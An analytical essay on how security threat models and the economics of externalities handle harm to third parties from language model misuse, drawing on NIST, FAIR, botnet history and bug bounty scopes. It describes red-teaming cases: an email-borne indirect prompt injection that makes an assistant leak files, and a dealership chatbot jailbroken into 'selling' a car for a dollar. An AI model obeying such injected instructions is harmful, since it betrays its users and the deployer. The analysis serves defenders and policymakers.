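# Harm to third parties and harm to asset owners in threat models of language model misuse

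## Assets, owners, attackers and victims in security threat models

A threat model states what a defender wants to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and what would count as failure. Security engineers write one before they choose defences, because a lock that keeps out burglars won't stop a dishonest clerk who has a key. Most threat models begin with something a person or organization owns, such as a bank's ledger or a company's web server. The owner pays to protect it because the owner would lose if an attack succeeded.

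Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly fit this pattern. A model's provider, the company that develops it or runs it for others, has servers, trade secrets and customer data to protect, like any other firm. But people can also misuse a model that is working perfectly, meaning they deliberately use it to harm others. A user might obtain instructions for a weapon, malicious software (malware) or, if the model also makes pictures, a sexual image of a classmate. The service stays up, no data leaks, and the provider may lose very little, but the misuse harms a third party, someone who neither owns nor uses the system.

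Providers try to prevent misuse with safeguards such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and checking who holds an account. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its provider has tried to block. The person a safeguard protects is usually a stranger to the provider, so the harm from leaving it out is at least partly an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision or transaction that causes it. It is an open question whether threat models that start from an owner can cover such victims, and who should then provide and pay for the safeguards.

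### Owners, assets and countermeasures

The usual account of who endangers what comes from the Common Criteria, a set of rules for evaluating the security of computer products that government agencies from twelve countries helped to develop. The rules are also published as an international standard, most recently as ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). In Common Criteria (2022), owners value assets and are responsible for safeguarding them, while threat agents seek to abuse the assets in ways contrary to the owners' interests. A threat is an adverse action by such an agent on an asset, which damages some property that gives the asset its value. The risk depends on how likely the threat is to occur and how bad the result would be. Owners reduce the risk with countermeasures (the 2022 edition calls them "controls"), which may be technical, like a firewall,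 or may be guards and office procedures.

Suppose an online shop keeps its customers' names and card numbers in a database. The database is the asset and the shop is its owner. One threat agent is a hired hacker. The shop's engineers would describe the hacker by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. Another is a careless employee, since threat agents don't have to intend harm, and even accidents count. The engineers estimate each risk, buy encryption and a firewall, and train the staff. The shop's managers accept the risk that remains, and they should be able to defend that decision by showing that the countermeasures would be enough if they worked, and that they do work.

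Asset owners can reasonably accept a risk largely because they are the ones who would suffer the harm. A shop that chooses a weak firewall mostly risks its own business, though it also risks its customers' card numbers. A provider that accepts the risk of its model writing malware accepts it on behalf of strangers who could be attacked with that malware.

Common Criteria (2017) defines an asset broadly enough to include the safety of third parties. An asset is anything on which someone places value, from the authenticity of votes in an election to the use of an expensive printer, and the document states that "almost anything can be an asset". But an asset needs an owner, who is responsible for safeguarding it. If third parties' safety were listed as an asset, a stranger who values her own safety would be its owner, and would be responsible for protecting it against a system she may never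 have heard of.

The provider can choose to treat a third party's safety as one of its own assets. The Common Criteria treats the statement of the security problem as "axiomatic", so evaluators take the assets and threats as given, and how anyone arrived at them is outside the scope. The statement can also protect third parties through organisational security policies, which are rules that the product or its surroundings must enforce and which legislators and regulators may write. The framework therefore covers third parties only if the owner chooses to include them or the law requires it.

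### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

An attack usually damages an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the official US federal definitions of these properties. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see or disclose information, including protections for personal privacy and proprietary information. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction, which includes ensuring that it is authentic and that its author cannot later disown it. Availability means timely and reliable access to information.

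An attacker who copies a shop's database breaks its confidentiality. Changing the delivery addresses breaks its integrity, and encrypting the database for ransom breaks its availability, even if the attacker never reads it.

NIST grades the potential impact of each such loss as low, moderate or high, depending on whether the effect would be limited, serious, or severe to catastrophic. The grade covers effects on individuals as well as on the organisation's operations and assets, so even this basic scale includes people other than the owner. In the Common Criteria, the list of properties is open, and the impairment of an asset "commonly includes, but is not limited to" the loss of these three.

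### Whose harm counts as risk

NIST's guidance on risk counts a wider range of victims. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines information security risk to include possible harm to an organisation's operations (including its reputation), its assets, individuals, other organisations and the nation. Only the first two belong to the owner. *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011), the companion guide to the whole process of risk management, gives the same list. In that guide, NIST also has organisations look for threats that an attacker directs *through* them against others, and identify the outsiders on whom they could impose risks, including "customers or served populations".

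It is less clear how far outside the organisation NIST meant to look. When it announced the guide to risk assessments, NIST described the individuals at risk as "part of or served by the organization", which sounds more like employees and patients than strangers.

Information security risks are, by definition, those that arise from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's definition of a threat similarly requires the damage to occur through an information system, by unauthorised access, by the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or by denial of service. These definitions cover the harm to an individual when a hospital leaks a patient's diagnosis, and the harm to a whole country that may follow when attackers shut down a power company's control system. They exclude harm that reaches the same people by some other route, however large it is.

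Suppose a fraudster with a paid chatbot account asks for a letter that appears to come from a bank's security department, urging an elderly customer to move her savings to a "safe" account. The model writes a good letter, and she moves the money and loses it. An assessor who applies the NIST definition to the provider's system may find nothing to record. The model wrote the letter from its general command of English, so nobody saw information that was off limits to them. Nobody tampered with the model or its data, and the provider's other customers had normal service.

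It seems better to accept that the fraud caused harm without violating any of the three properties. One could object that the provider's terms of use presumably forbid fraud, so perhaps the fraudster's access was unauthorised. But authorisation would then depend on the user's private intentions, which the provider cannot check at log-in, and "unauthorised access" would mean anything the owner would disapprove of.

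The pensioner may still matter to NIST, which lists security as one of several risks that an organisation faces, along with legal liability and safety. NIST intends its guidance to complement the management of all these risks, and a provider can treat her case as a safety risk. But the engineers who know how to think about determined attackers may then not deal with it, if they work from a definition of security risk that leaves her out.

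### Misuse enablement

A more recent work for NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has a category for cases like hers. It classifies attacks on AI systems partly by the attacker's goal. For generative systems, it lists availability breakdowns, integrity violations and privacy compromises, which are close to the traditional properties, and adds misuse enablement, in which an attacker deliberately gets around technical restrictions the owner has placed on a system's use. Its example is a restriction meant to keep the system from generating material that might hurt other people.

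Under the definition, an act is an attack because it breaks the owner's rule. But at least in the example that Vassilev and colleagues give, the rule is worth having because it protects someone other than the owner.

Harm can occur without the circumvention of a restriction. If a provider never blocked requests for malware, a user who asks for some has circumvented nothing, even if he then infects other people's computers with it. A restriction may also have nothing to do with harm. Vassilev and colleagues count a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, as a technical restriction. Under their wording, a traveller who talks an airline's chatbot into doing his algebra homework has carried out the same type of attack as someone who talks it into explaining nerve agents.

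The gap is widest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. For Vassilev and colleagues, retraining such a model to remove its refusals is an attack. But their definition doesn't cover what users do with a model that the developer released without refusals.

The previous edition, NIST (2024), defined the extra category differently. It used "abuse violations", which occur when an attacker repurposes a system's intended use to serve their own objectives. Its examples were promoting hate speech, generating media that incites violence against particular groups, and producing material for cyberattacks, including malicious code. This definition doesn't depend on the owner's restrictions, so it covers models with or without safeguards. Its weakness is that an engineer has to decide what the intended use of a general-purpose chatbot was.

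The 2025 wording spares the engineer that decision. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the techniques for getting round restrictions are often common to different models and different kinds of misuse, so it is possible to classify the techniques without specifying which misuse a developer is trying to prevent. This is a real convenience for anyone who tests models, since a tester can check whether a restriction held. What the restrictions ought to be is a separate matter, and a provider with very few of them would look very good on this measure. (One could also call a jailbreak an integrity attack, because it makes a model act against its owner's objectives, but Vassilev and colleagues keep the two aims apart.)

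### Four cases

In a simple theft, the attacker, the owner and the victim are easy to identify. With language models these roles shift, so it helps to write them down.

| Case | Attacker | Owner | Victim | Beneficiary | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker steals a shop's customer database | An outsider with no right of access | The shop | The shop and its customers | The hacker | Confidentiality |
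| A hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant leak its user's files | The sender of the email | The provider owns the assistant; the user owns the files | The user | The sender | Confidentiality of the files; arguably integrity of the assistant |
| A user obtains malware from a model | The user | The provider | People whose computers the malware infects | The user | None at the provider; possibly all three on the victims' computers |
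| A user makes a sexual image of a real person | The user | The provider | The person in the image | The user | None at the provider, and none in any system of the victim's |

The Common Criteria model best fits the case of the stolen database. The theft harms the shop's customers as well as the shop, but both want the database kept secure, so money the shop spends protecting itself also protects its customers.

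The email case involves a newer technique, which Vassilev and colleagues call indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's mail, and one message contains a sentence telling the assistant to send the user's files to an outside address. The assistant may treat that sentence as a command and follow it. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form meant for a name or a number. The roles are still familiar. The attacker is an outsider, and both the user and the provider want him stopped, since a user who loses files this way will complain to the provider or leave.

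In the malware and image cases, the attacker is an authorised, paying customer who logs in with his own password and uses the service as provided. Passwords and firewalls don't stop him because they are designed to keep outsiders out. The Common Criteria includes malicious users among its threat agents, but as people who abuse the owner's assets, and this attacker leaves those assets largely unharmed. Security engineers have dealt with outside victims before, for instance when attackers used botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, against strangers' websites, but those attackers had to break into the computers first.

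The customer is also often the only one who gains, apart from the provider, which collects a fee. He got what he asked for, so he does not complain to the provider. The victim would complain, but she may not know that a language model was involved, or whose model it was.

The malware case differs from the image case because malware damages somebody's computer, causing a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a system that the provider does not own. The victim's employer may well have a threat model that covers this loss. A generous reader of the NIST guidance could even treat the malware as a threat directed through the provider against another organisation.

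Suppose the user makes the fabricated image from a photograph that the woman herself made public. The image seriously harms her, but no information system loses anything. The user learns no secret about her, because the image is invented, and her accounts and devices are unchanged. NIST does mention personal privacy under confidentiality, but as something that restrictions on access to information protect, and here there was no hidden information to access.

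Malware is also the harder of the two for a provider to recognise. Much of what goes into it is dual use, meaning that the same capability serves harmful and legitimate purposes. For example, a program that probes a network for weaknesses is equally useful to an attacker and to a consultant hired by the network's owner to find them first. A malware author could perhaps also have found similar code elsewhere. How much the model contributed depends on its uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the tools already available. (The related notion of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it, likewise depends on the choice of baseline.) Someone with photo-editing software and enough time could have made the sexual image without the model, though probably a worse one, but most people who can prompt a chatbot could not have.

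## Earlier security problems whose victims were outside the system

Security engineers dealt with attacks that mostly hurt people outside the compromised system long before chatbots existed. In early 2000, vandals took over computers on poorly protected university networks and used them to shut down Yahoo and other large websites. The economist Hal Varian observed in *Managing Online Security Risks* (2000) that the universities found this a nuisance but did not bear most of the cost of the attack on Yahoo. A typical security analysis identifies a system's weak points and the people who could fix them. Varian wanted analysts to also ask what incentive those people have to fix them.

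### Why owners spend too little

Anderson (2001) argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that problems should be expected wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

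Unlike those customers and their bank, Yahoo and the owners of the computers that flooded it had no relationship. Anderson credits Varian with the point that someone might happily pay $100 for software to protect her own computer, but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

According to *Economics of Malware* (van Eeten and Bauer, 2008), a study for the OECD, a profit-maximising firm buys security only until the next euro spent would save it less than a euro of its own expected losses. Suppose a €10,000 filter would prevent an attack that has a one-in-ten chance of happening and would cost the firm €50,000 and outsiders €1 million. The filter would save the firm €5,000 on average, so the firm doesn't buy it, even though it would save the firm and outsiders together €105,000 on average. If a safeguard costs *c* and removes a probability *p* of an attack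 that costs the owner *L* and outsiders *E*, the owner buys it when *pL* > *c*, but it benefits society overall whenever *p*(*L* + *E*) > *c*. Better risk assessment won't close this gap, because the firm has already estimated its own losses correctly.

Other economists compared the problem to pollution. According to Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram in 2000 compared people who connect insecure PCs to the internet with people who burn coal, and proposed a market in vulnerability credits. Varian preferred to put legal liability on whoever could best manage the risk. For home computers, he thought that was the network operator.

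The argument has an important exception when outsiders can damage the firm's reputation or otherwise make it pay, because some of *E* then becomes part of *L*. The history of botnets and spam is largely about people finding ways to do this.

### Botnets

Later botnets drew heavily on home computers. The computers' owners were victims too, since somebody had broken into their machines, but many had little reason to notice. Van Eeten and Bauer point out that home users are particularly susceptible to malware that uses few of their own computer's resources but does a lot of damage to others.

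Internet service providers were better placed to act, because they could disconnect an infected customer. A committee of the British House of Lords concluded in 2007 that they had no incentive to do so, because the customer would call the help line and take up staff time. Van Eeten and Bauer disagreed. Every provider they interviewed that year described substantial efforts against malware, though no regulation required this, and most said their approach had changed around 2003.

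The providers had found that other people's problems were costing them money. One estimated that an incoming customer call cost it €8 and an outgoing one €16. Infected machines led to many such calls, and also to complaints from other networks, which could retaliate by refusing traffic. At one medium-sized provider, fraudsters opened more than a thousand email accounts and sent so much spam that the company's mail servers ended up on a blocklist, a shared list of addresses whose mail other networks reject. The company then got 30,000 calls from customers whose email was no longer arriving.

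After that, it spent millions on monitoring equipment and began to block port 25, the channel that infected machines use to send mail directly. Blocking the port cost nothing, but the security staff had needed years to get approval because the business side worried about inconveniencing clients. (These fraudsters had opened accounts with the company they abused, which makes them more like a chatbot's misusers than the people who hijacked the university machines.)

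The providers who agreed to talk were probably more conscientious than average, and they were describing their own conduct. Their efforts were also limited in scale. One large provider with over four million customers contacted about 1,000 a month. Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) calculated in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* that even if only 1% of its customers had infected machines, that would be 40,000 customers.

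They also analysed 138 million internet addresses that had contacted a spam trap, a domain that exists only to catch junk mail. Fifty internet providers accounted for over half of the addresses, and providers of similar size often differed a hundredfold in how many infected machines they had. So competition and regulation did not determine how much a provider did about the problem, and some could evidently have done far more.

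In 2007 a provider's chief technology officer told van Eeten and Bauer that floods of attack traffic did not affect the network, because it had spare capacity. That is less true now, because attacks on outsiders can be large enough to disrupt the network they come from. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime, reported that a botnet called Aisuru was sending so much traffic from infected devices that it disrupted service for other customers of the same American providers. The site also reported that the botnet's biggest attack by then had reached nearly 30 trillion bits per second.

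### Open mail relays

In the late 1990s, most mail servers were open relays, which passed on messages from anyone to anyone. Administrators left them open so that mail would still get through if a user's own server was down. Around 1997, networks were blocking advertisements from a company named Cyber Promotions, so it began sending them through other companies' servers. Spamhaus' *The return of the open relays* (2013), a history by an organisation that runs blocklists, reports that the spam annoyed its recipients, but also often saturated the relay's internet connection and took administrators hours to clean up.

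Many administrators closed their open mail relays only when blocklists began to list such relays. Recipients' servers then rejected everything from a listed relay, including its owner's legitimate mail, which gave the administrator a strong reason to close it and ask for removal from the list. Developers of mail software also made closed relays the default, so new administrators got the safe setting even if they didn't care about spam.

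The effort to stop mail servers from relaying strangers' messages worked quickly. Hoffman (2002), in *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, tested samples of 500 mail servers for a trade association. In January 1998, 51.8% of them relayed a stranger's message. By August 2002, only two servers did. The samples came from addresses on the association's own mailing lists, whose subscribers probably ran better servers than most people, but that bias is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

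The recipients of spam gained much less. During the last 18 months of Hoffman's surveys, open relays fell from 6.4% of the sample to under 1%, yet the amount of spam a typical user received rose significantly. Hoffman concluded that the amount of spam was unrelated to the number of open relays. That seems too strong, since spam might have grown even faster had the relays stayed open, but spammers clearly had alternatives. *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (Lindberg, 1999) had warned that if 99% of servers stopped relaying, spammers would use the remaining 1% or connect to recipients directly. According to Spamhaus, spammers moved on to other insecure servers and then, during 2003, to botnets.

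### Forged source addresses

The owner of a machine used as a relay or in a botnet was at least a minor victim, but a network that lets out data with forged sender addresses may not suffer at all. Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's address, but nothing in the packet proves that the address is genuine. An attacker can therefore send requests to many public servers under the victim's address, and the servers will reply to the victim with data that can be much larger than the requests. In 2018, an attack of this kind hit GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with 1.35 trillion bits per second.

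The network where the forged packets start could stop them by discarding outgoing packets whose source address isn't one of its own. Korczyński and Nosyk (2023), in *Source Address Validation*, explain why many networks don't do this. The filter stops such attacks from leaving the network that installs it but doesn't protect that network from attacks that start elsewhere, so its operator pays for a filter that benefits other networks.

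Standard advice since 2000 has told operators to filter out packets with invalid source addresses. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) found that at least a quarter of the networks tested still did not, and that filtering had not measurably increased in a decade. The researchers sent 1,877 private emails to networks that failed the test. The rate of repairs did not drop when the emails stopped, so the emails probably had no effect. Networks that had publicly committed to filtering were no more likely to do it than other networks. More recently, *Martians Among Us* (2025) found that packets with invalid source addresses were still far too common and attributed this to poor network hygiene.

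This fits Anderson's argument, but ignorance and neglect matter too. Operators can also filter in the other direction, by dropping packets that arrive from outside with a source address from inside the network. That filter protects the network that installs it, so self-interested owners should be keener on it, but Luckie and colleagues found it missing from at least two thirds of the networks they tested. Korczyński and Nosyk suggest that the large floods drew attention to outgoing packets, and operators overlooked the incoming ones. Making owners pay for harm to strangers would not by itself fix ignorance or neglect. Luckie and colleagues think the only likely way to reach the remaining networks is for equipment makers to turn on filtering by default.

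Blocklists were little help against these attacks because the forged source addresses conceal which network the packets came from. Luckie and colleagues believe that if victims could trace the attacks to a particular network, the damage to its reputation would already be a strong incentive to filter out forged packets.

### Authorised users as adversaries

Most of these attackers used somebody else's machine without permission. Closer precedents for chatbot misuse, where the user has permission, come from abuse between partners, privacy engineering and banknote forgery.

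Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker's Paradise*, studied how abusers use technology against their partners, drawing on 89 participants. Many of the attacks were technically unsophisticated. An abuser might log in with his partner's password and read her messages, or install a ready-made spying app (stalkerware) on her phone. Freed and colleagues call the attacker who logs in a "UI-bound adversary", an authenticated user who does harm through the ordinary menus and buttons.

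In some of these cases the abuser is also the asset owner. *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* (Slupska and Tanczer, 2021) analyses a smart lock, shifting the focus from risks to the system to risks to people. Under the Common Criteria, a man who buys the lock and controls its administrator account would decide what it should protect and from whom. The lock may then work exactly as he wishes while he uses it to monitor his partner or shut her out. A designer who has considered the partner can still help her because she lives with the device, for instance by letting everyone in the household see who controls the lock. A language model provider has no similar way to reach a stranger whom one of its users is about to defraud.

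*A Privacy Threat Analysis Framework* (2011), by Deng, Wuyts and colleagues, presented LINDDUN, a method that privacy engineers use to find threats to the people whom data describe. An analyst draws a diagram of how data move through a system and checks its parts against seven kinds of threat, whose initials form the method's name. These include linking separate records about a person, identifying the person from them, and non-repudiation, which means that a person cannot plausibly deny having done something. Whether non-repudiation is a defence or a threat depends on whose interests the analyst considers. NIST treats it as part of integrity and so worth protecting, because a bank wants to be able to prove that a customer ordered a transfer. But a whistleblower may need to be able to deny having sent a document.

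LINDDUN shows that threat modelling can start from someone other than the system's owner, but the victim's data must still be somewhere in the system. If a user uploads a woman's photograph to make a sexual image of her, the method can cover her because her data pass through the system. It is much less useful for people whose computers a user infects with malware that a model wrote, since the system may hold no data about them.

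Copiers and image software that block the reproduction of banknotes are perhaps the closest parallel to a model's refusal. The user is authorised and has not tampered with the copier, and the loss would fall on whoever accepts the counterfeit, while the copier's maker loses little. Hardly anyone has an honest need for a perfect copy of a banknote. The pressure for these controls came from the organised victims, the central banks, which are few, rich and strongly motivated to prevent counterfeiting. They also did much of the work. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings that copiers can recognise, and a group of central banks developed detection software that makers of image programs such as Adobe Photoshop adopted voluntarily. The victims of chatbot misuse, by contrast, are scattered, and most of them can't mark the things they want protected.

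### What carries over to language models

The economic argument applies almost unchanged to language models. A provider whose model helps to defraud strangers has the same reason to underspend on safeguards as the universities had in 2000, and the history of spam suggests that it would spend more if somebody could pass the loss back to it. Blocklists did this for spam because other networks could see which server it came from. A fraudulent letter doesn't normally show which model wrote it, if any did, so here the provider is more like a network that lets forged packets out. The spammers' move from relays to botnets also shows that a safeguard can work as intended on one system and do little for the victims if attackers can go elsewhere.

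The technical remedies carry over less well. The owner of a hijacked computer usually has her own reasons to want the intruder gone once she knows about him. Removing the malware ends that computer's part in the attacks, and she can go on using it as before. When a user elicits malware from a model, he hasn't broken into anything, so there is no intruder to remove. The provider can close his account, but he can still use the code and pass it to others.

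Abuse was also easier to detect in the older cases. A mail server can check whether the sender is one of its own users, and a router can compare a packet's source address with a list. These checks make mistakes, and some operators cited the risk of discarding legitimate traffic as a reason not to filter. But they don't depend on knowing what the sender intends, whereas an attacker and an honest programmer who ask a language model for dual-use code might word their requests identically.

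## The view that harm to third parties should be counted through the owner's losses

On one view of misuse, a language model provider should count harm to third parties through its own losses. It should estimate how much of the harm will come back to it as lawsuits, fines, lost customers or a damaged reputation, and spend on safeguards until the next dollar would save it less than a dollar. Third parties then need no category of their own in the threat model. Internet providers dealt with spam in a similar way, and began to take it seriously when other people's problems started to cost them money.

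One argument for this view is that a provider can estimate fairly well what a lawsuit or the loss of a large customer would cost it. It usually can't tell how much misuse of its model harmed a stranger, because it doesn't know who the stranger is, whether the attack worked, or whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model. An estimate of all the harm to the public would rest on guesses, which people could choose to justify more or less spending on safeguards. The provider's own losses are harder to misstate, since its accountants and insurers will eventually see the real figures.

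Managers also have to weigh safeguards against other expenses. A security team that can express misuse in dollars lost to the company can compare it with a power cut or a data breach, and is more likely to get funding. The security staff at the blocklisted internet provider got their way on port 25 only after spam began costing the company money.

Defenders of the view can also question a company's authority to decide what a stranger's safety is worth. A safeguard against malware will turn away some honest programmers, so somebody has to decide how much inconvenience the protection justifies. Legislatures and courts normally make such decisions, and the company can infer them from the fines and damages it would have to pay. If those are too low, defenders would change the liability rules rather than the company's accounting. So someone can hold this view and still think that providers spend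 far too little on safeguards today.

### How FAIR counts a loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, is a method for expressing security risks in money. In the FAIR Institute's standard, risk depends on how often a loss event is likely to happen and how much each one costs. To estimate how often, an analyst considers how frequently attackers come into contact with the asset, how likely they are to act when they do, and how their capability compares with the strength of the defences.

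The owner's losses can be primary or secondary. The FAIR Institute's *Second Thoughts on Secondary Loss in FAIR. What Are Your Thoughts?* discusses a definition of the primary stakeholder as "the person or organization that owns the asset at risk". Primary losses come from the attack itself and from the owner's response, such as investigating the incident or replacing a damaged server. Secondary losses come from the reactions of outsiders, or "secondary stakeholders". The FAIR Institute's examples are customers or employees whose personal information leaked, and regulators who can levy fines.

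The word "secondary" confuses beginners. The FAIR Institute's *Primary vs. Secondary Loss in FAIR™ Analysis* answers a student who asked how a fine could be secondary when it directly reduces the company's profit. A fine is usually secondary because an outsider imposes it in reaction to the event, and the label doesn't depend on how directly the company pays.

The FAIR Institute defines six forms of loss to the organisation: lost productivity, response costs, replacement costs, lost competitive advantage, fines and judgments, and damage to reputation. An analyst sorts all costs into these forms, so the theft of a stranger's savings does not count until it leads to a lawsuit or bad publicity for the organisation.

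Outsiders don't always react, so the analyst must estimate separately how often they do. Suppose an event happens *f* times a year and costs the owner *P* directly, and that outsiders react with probability *r*, which costs the owner a further *S*. The owner's expected yearly loss is then *f* × (*P* + *r* × *S*). Analysts usually work with ranges instead of single numbers, but they combine them in the same way.

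When somebody misuses a model that keeps working, *P* is close to zero, and the sum depends almost entirely on *r* and *S*. If a pensioner loses her savings to a fraudster's well-written letter, her loss adds nothing to the sum unless she, or someone acting for her, finds out that a model wrote the letter.

If a harmed third party finds out and hires a lawyer, she becomes a danger to the provider. The FAIR Institute's discussion quotes a document from the Open Group, a standards body, in which outsiders who begin acting against the owner's assets are "most accurately viewed as 'secondary threats'". The term fits the analyst's task of predicting what the owner will have to pay, though it sounds callous, because a lawsuit costs the owner as much whether or not it is justified.

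### Jailbreaks that hurt the company running the chatbot

Some jailbreaks mainly harm the company that deploys the chatbot. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with anything a customer said and to describe each answer as a legally binding offer. He then asked to buy a new Tahoe SUV for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. The dealer did not hand over a car, but screenshots of the conversation spread widely and other people tried to manipulate the chatbot too.

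An analyst could assess this case using FAIR alone. The dealer faced ridicule, some wasted staff time and a small risk that a customer would try to enforce such an offer in court. All of these are the dealer's own losses, and no third party was worse off. The dealer also had good reason to fix the problem, and could weigh the cost of a better chatbot against the cost of having none.

Security guidance often describes the consequences of attacks on AI systems as if they all fell on the system's owner or users. *Input threats*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, lists user trust, availability and reputational impact among the wider consequences of attacks made through a model's inputs. For incidents with AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text, OWASP recommends grading severity by the impact on data, systems or users. This grading would miss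 the harm to the pensioner, who is not a user, because the fraud did not damage the provider's data or systems. NIST's category of misuse enablement also focuses on the owner, since it defines the attack by the restriction that the owner set.

It helps to record each party's losses separately. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, distinguish content creators, developers, providers, end users and society as a whole, which "may be indirectly harmed" by the use of language models. An analyst using such a list would record the one-dollar Tahoe as a loss to the provider and a fraudulent letter as a harm to society. FAIR requires the analyst to count the harm from the letter as a loss to the provider, which includes only the part that somebody makes the provider pay.

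### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each year there is a 2% chance that someone uses a provider's model to cause $500 million of harm to outsiders. Investigators trace the misuse to the provider one time in ten. When they do, the provider pays $100 million, or 20% of the harm, and loses another $5 million through damage to its reputation.

The expected harm to outsiders is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million a year. For the provider, *f* is 0.02, *P* is zero, *r* is 0.1 and *S* is $105 million, so its expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × $105 million, or $0.21 million a year.

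Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of misuse and cost $2 million a year. On average, it would save outsiders $5 million a year and the provider $105,000. A provider that correctly applies the method, counting only its own losses, will reject the safeguard. It would buy the safeguard only if it cost less than $105,000 a year. At any cost between that and about $5 million, the provider would reject a safeguard that is worth having for society.

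The 2% chance of misuse does not affect the provider's share of the harm, because a higher chance raises the total harm and the provider's expected loss in proportion. Better forecasts of attacks, which many security analysts would try first, therefore do not narrow the gap between the two. The gap exists because people rarely trace the misuse, and the provider pays little when they do. The provider expects to bear one tenth of 21%, or 2.1%, which is about two cents of each dollar of harm.

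It takes a large change in these assumptions to make the safeguard worth buying:

| Chance of tracing | Share of damage paid | Loss of reputation | Provider's expected yearly loss | Provider's saving from the $2 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | $5 million | $0.21 million | $0.105 million |
| 100% | 20% | $5 million | $2.1 million | $1.05 million |
| 10% | 100% | $5 million | $1.01 million | $0.505 million |
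| 50% | 100% | $5 million | $5.05 million | $2.525 million |
| 10% | 20% | $1.9 billion | $4 million | $2 million |

Neither perfect tracing nor full compensation is enough on its own to make a provider's expected loss match the harm. A court could make up for poor tracing by multiplying the damages, but if investigators catch the provider one time in ten, it would have to lose $5 billion each time to match a harm of $500 million. Many companies would go bankrupt well before that, and a company has no financial reason to care how far a judgment exceeds what it owns.

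The defender's best reply concerns the last row of the table. $5 million may be far too low an estimate of the reputational damage to a company whose model helped to kill people or shut down a hospital. If the provider was worth $500 billion, a loss of $1.9 billion would be only about 0.4% of its value, and a fall of that size is easy to imagine after a disaster. The provider might also fear that a government would shut it down. This reply seems right for spectacular misuse, but it is much less convincing for frauds that take a few thousand dollars each from many scattered people, even if they total the same $500 million, because few victims will learn which model was involved and newspapers will ignore most of the cases.

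However accurately a provider estimates the damage to its reputation, it can still reduce its expected losses without benefiting outsiders. In the example, halving the chance that anyone traces the misuse to the provider, from 10% to 5%, would save it $0.105 million a year, exactly as much as the safeguard would. OWASP recommends that companies log who used a model and what it produced, so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. A provider that looked only at its expected losses might prefer to keep fewer logs. Not collecting evidence usually doesn't count as destroying it, so a defender's reply that destroying evidence is risky and often illegal would usually not apply.

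### What vendors pay outside researchers to find

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. The public rules of these programmes are one of the few places where a provider states which reports it will pay for and how much.

In April 2023, OpenAI launched its bug bounty program, which offered $200 to $20,000 to researchers who helped keep its "technology and company secure" (OpenAI, 2023). The rules excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they also had a verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. OpenAI's reason, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, was that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked people to report these issues through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

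OpenAI (2025) made the same distinction in a policy on public vulnerability records, which covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems, software or data, but excludes jailbreaks. The software company Red Hat likewise does not classify problems with harmful content as security vulnerabilities.

Microsoft at first judged a manipulated response by who saw it. Its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) put a response out of scope if only the attacker saw it, because its impact was then "limited to the attacker themselves". A response was more serious if other users saw it or if it influenced decisions that affected them. This rule is sound only if an answer affects no one except the people who read it or are subject to such a decision. That is the case when a user tricks a chatbot into insulting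 him, but not when he gets malware from it and sends it to a hospital. Microsoft still considered the out-of-scope cases relevant and asked researchers to report them through each product's feedback channel.

Microsoft's current classification goes further. It lists content-related issues, including material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as "malicious uses", where a model greatly reduces the effort, expertise or resources that a harmful activity requires. Microsoft welcomes reports about harm to society, but for these issues it decides only whether to investigate and assigns no severity. By contrast, it rates as critical both the theft of a confidential model and an attack that steals another user's data without that user clicking on anything. The bounty for its office assistant, M365 Copilot, has a narrower scope and typically pays nothing for injected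 instructions that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker.

Google already rewarded reports of abuse that involves no break-in. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a feature that people can turn against "a user or platform" in ways its designers did not foresee. One example is a technique for flooding a business's Google Maps listing with fake reviews. Rewards of up to $13,337 depended partly on how many users were at risk.

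When Google added AI products to this programme in October 2023, it excluded jailbreaks in a researcher's own session and harmful uses that were "already possible with other tools", such as obtaining dangerous information that is already online. The second exclusion is a test of marginal risk compared with everything publicly available. That test works well for a single fact that anyone can look up, but badly if the model assembles in a minute what a beginner would need weeks to find and understand. Microsoft's wording about effort and expertise covers that case better.

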